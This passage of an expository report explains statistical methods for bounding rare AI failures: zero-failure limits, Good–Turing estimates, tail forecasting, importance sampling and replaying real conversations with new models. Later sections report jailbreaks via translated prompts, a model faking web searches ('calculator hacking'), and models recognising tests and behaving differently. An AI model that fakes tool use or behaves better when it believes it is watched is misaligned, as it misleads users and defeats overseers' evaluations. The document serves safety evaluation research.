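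Nobody knows the inputs precisely. Testing shows how often the shop's testers succeed, but experts have to judge how well real fraudsters would do. They also have to estimate how many will try, since the shop's records omit fraud that nobody noticed. For rare disasters, there may be no records of harm at all.

Suppose the shop's experts give a range for each factor that they are 90% sure contains the true value.

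| Factor | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts a year | 500 | 5,000 |
| Success rate | 0.5% | 5% |
| Loss per success | £50 | £500 |

Multiplying the three low values gives £125 a year, and multiplying the three high ones gives £125,000. The three factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme if their errors are independent. If each factor follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the yearly loss is about £540 to £29,000, with a median of about £4,000. The average is about £8,200, twice the median, because the loss can be much further above the median than below it.

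Three estimates that are each uncertain by a factor of 10 give a result that is uncertain by a factor of about 54. If the experts share a bias, for example because they all underestimate how organised the fraudsters are, the true range is wider. Estimates for a new kind of AI misuse may be much more uncertain.

A range like this may not settle a decision. A filter that costs £6,000 a year and halves the loss would save about £4,100 a year on average, so the shop should probably not buy it, but it would save £14,500 if the loss were at the top of the range. Unlike a single severity score, the calculation shows how uncertain the loss is and what to investigate. If the shop logged attempts well enough to know their number within a factor of two, the uncertainty in the yearly loss would fall from a factor of 54 to about 28.

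### People whom the threat model leaves out

A range for the estimated risk covers only uncertainty about the threats that the assessors included. Any threat they omitted adds zero to the total, however carefully they estimate the rest.

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that these omissions follow a pattern. Teams in a few countries write the standard safety tests, mostly in English, and tend to include the harms they know. Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population that a threat model describes and the population that uses the system. An automated attacker can search a fixed list of harms more thoroughly than people can, but this doesn't reveal whether the list is missing any harms.

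Medicine has had similar gaps. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. The calibration was sound for the people it included, but a 2020 study found that the devices showed dangerously low oxygen as normal nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

Gaikwad looked for a gap in a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by giving it harmful requests from HarmBench in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A second model labelled the responses safe or unsafe. It labelled none of the 75 English responses unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 (9.3%) in the other languages. If 30% of a system's requests came in those languages, an English-only test would put the overall rate of unsafe responses at zero when it was about 2.8%.

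The 375 responses aren't independent, because they answer the same 75 requests in five languages, but the difference is too large for that to explain it. In Swahili alone, eight responses were unsafe. A more serious concern is that the judge may wrongly flag harmless responses more often in Yoruba than in English. This could produce a gap between the languages even if there is no real difference, just as unequal errors made two equally safe systems look different. Gaikwad acknowledges that nobody checked the labels with native speakers or a stronger model.

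Developers might close such gaps by fixing problems that users report after release. Gaikwad accepts that this helps, and notes that in late 2023 researchers reported that translated requests jailbroke GPT-4 79% of the time. The 9.3% rate is for a different model, so the fall is weak evidence of progress. Developers are also less likely to hear about harm to people whom English-language news seldom covers, because incident databases rely mostly on that news.

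Gaikwad proposes bringing in evaluators who live and work where the system will be used, and funding them permanently instead of relying on goodwill. Benchmarks should state which languages, legal systems and settings they cover. Assessors should also separately report how efficiently a method searches a given threat model and how quickly evaluators add kinds of harm that nobody had listed.

The proposal is sensible, and declaring coverage takes little effort, but the experiment supports only part of it. The requests came from HarmBench's existing list, so the results suggest that known harms get through in other languages. They don't test whether local evaluators would find unknown harms. The claim that they would relies mainly on precedents such as the oximeters. Gaikwad says it would count against this claim if an automated attacker, confined to an English-centred list, found harms specific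 to other societies as often as evaluators from those societies do.

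## How rare a failure can testing rule out?

None of the 75 English responses in Gaikwad's experiment was unsafe, but the true rate could still be nearly 4%. A test that finds no failures sets an upper limit on how often a known kind of failure occurs, and that limit depends on the number of trials.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The probability that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the p at which this probability falls to 5%, because a system with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests:

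(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For the 520 prompts in AdvBench, 3/n gives a limit of 0.58% and the exact formula gives 0.57%, or one failure in 174. Lowering the limit by a factor of ten takes ten times as many trials, all without a failure. The limit rises to about 4.7/n with one failure and 6.3/n with two.

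The formula applies to independent trials, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs gives a standard but approximate correction, which divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%.

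Assessors also have to say what counts as a trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, which lists 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, but did not report how many of them were harmful. Users receive individual responses, but readers of the report can estimate only the share of prompts that led to a harmful response, not the share of responses that were harmful.

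### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars, with each mile as a trial. For a confidence level C and a probability R of getting through a mile without a failure, the number of failure-free miles needed is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show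 that self-driving cars cause no more injuries than human drivers.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the target, and a single death would raise the target to about 435 million miles. Waymo also used many versions of its software over those miles, so they are better evidence about the fleet's history than about the current version. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. It also advises against using national averages as a benchmark because crash rates vary from place to place.

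Waymo's data do support a conclusion about serious injuries. Over its first 220.6 million miles, the company reports 47 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas, a reduction of 94%, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 50. The 95% upper limit for a count of 3 is 7.8, so a true rate above about 16% of the human rate would be unlikely to produce so few crashes, if the human benchmark is right.

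An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles in four cities, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, one of the four cities, Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers, as Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports. The study ended in 2024, and in Waymo's later figures, its rate of injury crashes in Austin was 79% below that of human drivers. The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different types of crash and different periods. But since the study's comparison with human drivers varied by city, a regulator in a fifth city couldn't have relied on the average of the first four.

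### What a clean result does to the odds

An upper limit of 0.57% doesn't mean that the failure rate is below 0.57% with 95% probability. That probability also depends on what the assessors had reason to believe before the test. Kaur therefore calculates how far a clean result should change their beliefs. Suppose they are choosing between two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p or that it is half of p. A clean result multiplies the odds on the higher rate by

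Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−np/2)

With 520 prompts and p = 1%, Λ is 0.073, so assessors who began with even odds should now give the higher rate a probability of about 7%. With p = 0.1%, Λ is 0.77 and they should still give it 44%, because seeing no failures is weaker evidence when failures are rarer.

The table gives the number of clean, independent trials needed for four standards of evidence.

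| Standard | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odds on the higher rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system with rate p has less than a 5% chance of a clean result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur calls the error in the second row false certification. Its probability comes from the same calculation as the zero-failure bound. A model with a 1% failure rate has a 0.99²⁹⁹ chance, just under 5%, of passing 299 independent tests without a failure.

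Which row applies depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, and at first thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Release becomes the better choice only when the odds that the model is unsafe have fallen to 1 to 100.

Kaur then asks what 100,000 trials could achieve. Setting e^(−np/2) to one half gives

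p = 2 ln 2 / 100,000 ≈ 0.0014%

Below that rate, 100,000 clean trials can't meet even the weakest standard in the table, which is halving the odds. The budget of 100,000 is an assumption. A developer that automates both the prompts and the judging may be able to run a million trials, which would lower the floor to 0.00014%. The floor also applies only to distinguishing a rate from half that rate. 100,000 clean trials still rule out rates above 0.003% with 95% confidence.

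The algebra is correct, but one comparison is easy to misread. Kaur calculates that at a 1% harm rate, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. The single failure also favours the lower rate, rather than counting against the model, because a model would fail about five times in 520 prompts at a 1% rate and two or three times at 0.5%. One failure divides the odds on the higher rate by about 7, and no failures divide them by about 14. When the lower rate is half the higher one, as here, a single failure in 520 prompts raises those odds only if the higher rate is below about 0.27%.

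### Attacks that work on safe models too

Skilled attackers can provide more evidence with far fewer trials. Suppose a team of experts runs a whole campaign against a model, adapting each attempt to the last. Let q₁ be the probability that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

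Λ = (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

In Kaur's invented example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to reduce the odds that a model's harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by the same factor.

Suppose another team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones. Its overall attack success rate is higher than the first team's, but its failure lowers the odds that a model is unsafe only to two-thirds of their previous value. Five failed campaigns by this team provide slightly less evidence than one by the first, so the difference per campaign is about fivefold on the logarithmic scale Kaur's paper uses, not the two orders of magnitude the paper describes. If a team breaks 90% of both safe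 and unsafe models, its failure provides no evidence.

A campaign of a hundred prompts counts as one trial here, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. A second trial requires a new team that doesn't know what the first team tried.

Both q₁ and q₀ are hard to measure. To measure q₁, testers can attack a reference model they know is unsafe. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks on them succeed. If the model under test detects the test and behaves more safely than usual, while the reference model does not, the measured q₁ will be too high and the clean result will look more convincing than it is. Measuring q₀ is harder, because testers need a model they already know is acceptable.

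### Forecasting from near misses

A test that only counts failures treats a model that refuses a request every time like one that complies once in 10,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that difference to forecast failures that a small test is unlikely to contain. They start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The forecast takes five steps:

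1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and pair each with the share of queries that score at least as high. With 1,000 queries, the highest score goes with 1/1,000 and the tenth highest with 10/1,000.
4. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
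5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use. This gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) converts the score back to a probability. (The paper's printed formula has the wrong sign for b.)

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks in size by a third, from −6 to −4, when the number of queries grows tenfold. If ψ follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, to −2.67 and then −1.78. The worst of 10,000 queries should therefore elicit the behavior about 0.2% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

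The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the upper tail approaches one of three standard shapes, of which the Gumbel produces a straight line. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect a Gumbel tail, but ten points from a small test can't confirm that the tail keeps this shape far beyond the data.

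The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 900 of these to forecast how likely the most effective of 90,000 others was to elicit the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases.

Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average, so a factor of ten is not a reliable margin of error for a developer.

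The method underestimated the risk in 34% of its forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. An unbiased method would underestimate the risk half the time, so this one tends to overestimate it, but its underestimates would still have made a developer too confident.

To save computing time, most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, although a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full responses and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed in more than half its attempts.

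A developer also needs to know the chance of at least one failure across all queries. This chance can be high even if each query is very unlikely to cause a failure, because small probabilities add up over many queries, as they do over repeated attempts at one request. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.001%, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

### Making rare responses common

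Forecasts of this kind depend on measuring very small probabilities, which takes many samples if testers have to wait for rare responses to appear. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling, in which testers make the model unsafe, sample from the unsafe version, and then correct the estimate for the change.

To make the model unsafe, they compare its internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and add the average difference to its activity while it writes. They then weight each harmful response by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

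estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P_original(xᵢ) / P_unsafe(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of responses, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if a judge finds response xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unsafe version gives 100 harmful responses in 500 attempts, and each of those was 2,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate is 100/(500 × 2,000), or 0.01%. The original model would probably have given no harmful responses in 500 attempts.

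On five small open-weight models, the method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per query, and it used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For queries where the probability of a harmful response is far below one in 10,000, the ordinary samples contain too few harmful responses to check the method. The method could also miss a type of harmful response that the original model occasionally gives but the unsafe version rarely does.

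Testing only one response per request can miss many failures. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely response to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the responses were harmful. After 10,000 samples per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful response. Some of these may be the judge's mistakes, which also add up over repeated attempts. But the same judge flagged at least one response for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B, so its mistakes probably don't explain most of the rise.

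Even an accurate estimate for one query is a poor guide to other queries. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most effective rewording raised Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful response from about one in a million to 19%.

### Searching by levels of severity

Testers need a model's weights to steer it in this way, so an outside assessor often can't use importance sampling on a commercial model. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, vary the prompts instead, and only need to see the responses. Their method, RareTrap, breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones:

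P(severe) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(severe | last level)

They applied it to responses that run on far too long, which waste computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they first tried 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. They made small random changes to the prompts behind those responses and kept only changes that stayed above 878 tokens. The longest tenth of this new set had at least 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth of the next had at least 8,118. In the last set, about a third reached the target of 20,000. The estimated probability is therefore

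0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 0.03%

The whole search took 3,700 prompts. The same number of independent prompts would have produced about one such response, which is too few for a useful estimate.

Eshra and colleagues compared the average estimates with direct sampling in four cases, and the two agreed in each. They don't claim accuracy for probabilities far below those they could check.

RareTrap needs a severity scale with steps between harmless and severe. Length provides such a scale, but a yes-or-no judgement of whether a model complied with a harmful request gives the search no intermediate levels to target. Importance sampling works with yes-or-no judgements. It estimates how often a model fails on a given query, whereas RareTrap estimates what fraction of a chosen population of prompts makes a model fail.

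The population of prompts a test draws from can matter more than the sampling method. RareTrap's prompts are strings of 40 tokens, which a program picks by turning random numbers into points in a small language model's vocabulary. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Sonnet, so the prompts hardly resemble ordinary traffic. When the researchers switched to another model's vocabulary, the share of prompts that made Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 run past 20,000 tokens fell from 54.5% to 0.9%. They present their results as measures for comparing models, not as failure rates to expect in use.

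### Inputs drawn as real ones will be

To turn any of these results into a failure rate in use, assessors need the linking assumption that real inputs will arise in the same way as the test inputs. Methods that search for rare events deliberately oversample them and then correct for this, but the corrected rate applies only to the population that the testers chose. Jones and colleagues took their test and deployment queries from the same pool. Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen queries, but they split the reworded requests at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both the test queries and the unseen ones.

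Suppose a share w of real inputs comes from conditions that the test never sampled, and the model might fail on all of them. After n clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate in use is about

(1 − w) × 3/n + w

If w is 1%, a million trials without a failure give a limit of 1.0003%, and a billion would still give about 1%. Past a certain point, assessors learn more by finding out what is in the missing 1% than by running more trials.

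Developers can reduce w by drawing test inputs from recent real use, as Jones and colleagues suggest. This works less well against attackers, who don't choose their queries at random. If one query in a million gets past the safeguards and an attacker finds it, the attacker can send that query every time.

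## How much failure of unknown kinds is left after testing?

The rule of three and similar limits apply to a kind of failure that an auditor can name. An auditor who reads 10,000 recent conversations with a chatbot will see some kinds of failure many times and others only once. The auditor can use the kinds seen only once to help estimate how often the chatbot will fail in ways that have not yet appeared.

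### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose the auditor puts each conversation in one class, either "no failure" or one of 20 kinds of failure. Five kinds appear exactly once, four appear twice, three appear three times and eight appear more often. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next conversation shows an unseen kind is

kinds seen exactly once / number of cases = 5 / 10,000 = 0.05%

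or about 500 per million conversations.

We can see why this works by setting aside each of the 10,000 conversations in turn and checking whether its kind appears in the other 9,999. It is missing for exactly five conversations, each the only example of its kind. If the next conversation comes from the same source, it should therefore have about a 5 in 10,000 chance of being a kind not seen before.

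The estimate is a combined rate for all unseen kinds of failure. The 0.05% could consist of five kinds that each occur once in 10,000 conversations, or 500 kinds that each occur once in a million. The estimate also depends on how the auditor groups failures. If the auditor splits "invents a source", seen ten times, into ten kinds by subject, 15 kinds appear once instead of five, and the estimate triples although the chatbot is the same. Assessors should therefore set the grouping rules before they count.

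The same counts predict how many new kinds a longer audit would find. With f₁ for the number of kinds seen once, f₂ for those seen twice and so on, and t for the number of extra cases as a multiple of the original number, the Good–Toulmin estimate is

new kinds ≈ t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − …

For 5,000 more conversations, t is 0.5 and the first three terms give 2.5 − 1 + 0.4, or about two new kinds of failure. The auditor can check this estimate by reading the extra conversations. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar warn in *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) that the formula can become unstable when t is above 1.

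### From code-breaking and ecology to software

*Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953, reporting on wartime work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre. Ecologists had a similar problem when they caught some of the animals in a forest and wanted to know how many species they had missed. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Fisher, Corbet and Williams approached it by counting rarely caught species, and how Efron and Thisted later treated Shakespeare's writings as the sample and words as the species. In both cases, new types appear more slowly as the sample grows, long before all of them have been found.

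Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied these methods to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer tests software with huge numbers of generated inputs. Each path that an input takes through the code counts as a species, and a path that ends in a crash counts as a separate one. In one example, a fuzzer tested a widely used image library for 12 hours. After 63.6 million inputs, it had covered 447 paths exactly once, so about 7 in a million further inputs should take a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, it had covered only 95 paths exactly once, which lowered the estimate to 0.8 in a million. The fuzzer had found no crashes by then, so any crash would be a new species, and the estimated chance that the next input causes one is at most 0.8 in a million.

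The number of unseen species is harder to estimate than their combined probability. A common formula, f₁² / (2f₂), gave an estimate of about 6,400 total paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24 hours. After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392, so the second estimate was too low.

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the next case comes from the same population as the earlier ones, but many fuzzers learn from their results and concentrate on promising inputs. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz point out in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that this raises the chance of finding a given error as the test goes on. Ecologists have the same problem when they search harder near a rare find, and *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests developing corrections like theirs for software. Red teams also build on attacks that worked, so the failures they see only once are a poor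 guide to what ordinary users will meet.

Counting can also go wrong when one case reveals several kinds at once. An input that reaches a new function may run twenty blocks of code for the first time, which adds twenty to the count for a single discovery. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) finds that the Good–Turing estimate is too high in such programs. An auditor who logs three new kinds of failure from one odd conversation would inflate the estimate in the same way.

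### Is the estimate an upper limit?

In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) propose using the estimate to decide when to release software. They treat each report from a beta test, a trial release to volunteers, as a random draw from the user population. They say that the share of reports whose defect appears only once is a conservative upper bound on the probability that a user meets an unseen defect. They reason that the estimate counts every defect seen once as unseen, although some are known defects that happened to appear only once.

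The claim holds on average, but only by a tiny margin. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) shows that the average amount by which the estimate exceeds the true probability is always below 1/n, which is 0.01 percentage points for 10,000 conversations. A single estimate can be off by much more. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs. With 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true probability 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true probability in only 53% of samples.

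With 100 reports that share rose to 89%, mainly because 89% of the samples had already found all 20 bugs, which left nothing to underestimate. In the other samples at least one bug was missing, so at least 5% of users would meet an unseen bug. The estimate could reach 5% only if at least five bugs had each appeared exactly once, and on average fewer than one did, so it was too low in nearly all of these samples. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call the estimate noisy and mention that developers can bound the sampling error separately, but a release decision needs that extra step.

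The estimate is also zero whenever no kind appears exactly once. If each of the auditor's five rarest kinds had appeared twice, the estimate would have dropped from 0.05% to zero. Unseen kinds could still exist, because a kind that occurs in 0.02% of conversations has a 14% chance of not appearing in 10,000 of them.

To get a limit that holds with 95% confidence, assessors have to add a margin. A formula in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) works for any distribution of kinds:

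margin = 1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / n)

where γ is the permitted chance of being wrong. For 10,000 conversations and a γ of 5%, the margin is 5.1 percentage points, a hundred times the estimate itself. *Concentration inequalities* gives a formula that is tighter when the sample contains few kinds:

margin = [√(6K ln(4/γ)) + 5 ln(4/γ)] / n

Here K is the number of kinds seen, which is 21 if "no failure" counts as a kind. The margin is then about 0.45 points. The formula assumes that the number of conversations follows a Poisson distribution.

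Assessors can do better by splitting the conversations at random into two halves, listing the kinds of failure in the first, and counting the conversations in the second that show an unlisted kind. Each conversation in the second half is then an ordinary trial. If six of the 5,000 show an unlisted kind, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such conversations is 11.8/5,000, or 0.24%. Adding the new kinds to the list can only lower that rate, so the limit also holds for the full audit. If none of the 5,000 showed an unlisted kind, the limit would still be 0.06%.

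| Result for the 10,000 conversations | Share | Per million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good–Turing estimate | 0.05% | 500 |
| 95% limit from splitting the sample | 0.24% | 2,400 |
| 95% limit that uses the number of kinds | 0.50% | 5,000 |
| 95% limit for any distribution | 5.1% | 51,000 |

Better formulas can reduce the error only so far. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), for a sample of this size, the typical error of the Good–Turing estimate can reach about 0.8 points if the distribution is unfavourable, and no estimator can guarantee a typical error below about 0.5 points.

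Small samples make the estimate especially unstable. In an example from Vipulanandan and colleagues, a language model answers the same question 15 times and gives six different answers, three of them once. The estimated chance of a new answer is 20%, but it would have been 13% if one of those three had come up a second time in place of a more common answer. They propose a correction that pulls the estimate towards 50%, more strongly when rare kinds dominate the sample. It made estimates more stable in many of their 360 experiments. But with their settings it would raise the auditor's estimate of 0.05% only to about 0.054%, so it can't replace a confidence limit.

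Public bug archives usually contain one report per defect, no matter how many users encountered it, so nearly every defect would look rare. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas instead recommend automatic crash data, which record each encounter. They acknowledge that their figure gives a cosmetic glitch the same weight as a crash at sign-in.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

An audit of past conversations describes the model that took part in them. A new model has no such record before its release, so Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, have it continue conversations that people held with an older one. The method, which they developed at OpenAI, has five steps:

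1. Take a random sample of recent conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and discard the old model's reply.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit that looks for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the list.
4. Add any new kinds, fix the grading instructions, and use the share of replies that show each kind as the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare.

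The researchers analysed about 1.3 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and false claims about using a tool. They fixed the final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

The method was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Nine of the 13 cases were retrospective, but the simulation was also right in all four GPT-5.4 cases.

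The simulation was less successful at predicting exact rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared the simulation with a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better). It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about large changes, but they can't tell before release which kinds will change.

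The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The previous model did this in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7, but it roughly tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Any remaining difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulation, not from a change in what users asked. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

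Tools are the hardest part to simulate, because a replayed agent must not send real emails or change live files. The researchers had another language model invent the tools' responses, then showed a judge a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first the judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the simulator was given the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network access.

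### Could the replay find a new kind of failure?

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues report that their audit of replayed conversations would have found it before release. This finding is retrospective and covers only one fairly common behaviour, and they describe it as limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations after release found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. The researchers calculated that a kind occurring in 28.6 conversations per million should appear 20 times on average in such a sample, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are at most ten new kinds, the chance that at least one kind this common appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%. Ten kinds just below that rate could still add up to about 286 failures per million conversations.

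The calculation also assumes that the audit notices every kind of failure that appears at least ten times, and one rediscovered behaviour is weak evidence for this. Much rarer failures would probably not appear in a sample of this size.

### Models that recognise a test

A test result with no failures is evidence about real use only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of test conversations. In 10,000 test conversations, it would behave as it does in ordinary use in only 100. There is a 37% chance that none of those 100 shows a failure, in which case the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.03% when it is really 1%. The Good–Turing estimate has the same weakness because it is based on the kinds of failure seen exactly once, so it can't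 count kinds that the model never shows in tests.

Williams and colleagues compared how easily GPT-5.2 could distinguish different kinds of conversation from real use. They asked separate copies of the model to classify each conversation as real or a test. They also checked the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for any reasoning about how someone might be grading or overseeing it.

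| Type of conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against overseers) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
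| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Replayed conversations therefore avoid most of the signs that a conversation is a test, such as exam-style questions. The first column shows what the model can recognise when asked, which may be more than it recognises during a task. The figures in the other two columns may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

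Anthropic's tests of newer models suggest that this happens. The company withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios because it did not trust them to represent real behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model often stated that it was in a test, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised tests without mentioning them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes test recognition and reasoning about grading as occurring at "significant" rates and not always being visible in what the models write.

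A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* cites work by Rajamanoharan and Nanda titled *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*. A model can also mistake real work for a test, as Mythos 5 did when it attacked real targets during a security exercise. GPT-5.2 classified about one in twenty real conversations as tests, so such mistakes could also occur in ordinary use. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

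### When use itself changes

Both the Good–Turing estimate and the replay method rely on past conversations. Suppose the chatbot gains a tool for booking travel, 5% of later conversations use it, and the chatbot fails in some new way in 2% of those. These new failures occur in 0.1% of all later conversations, twice the auditor's original estimate. The old conversations contain no bookings, so none of the 95% limits covers these failures.

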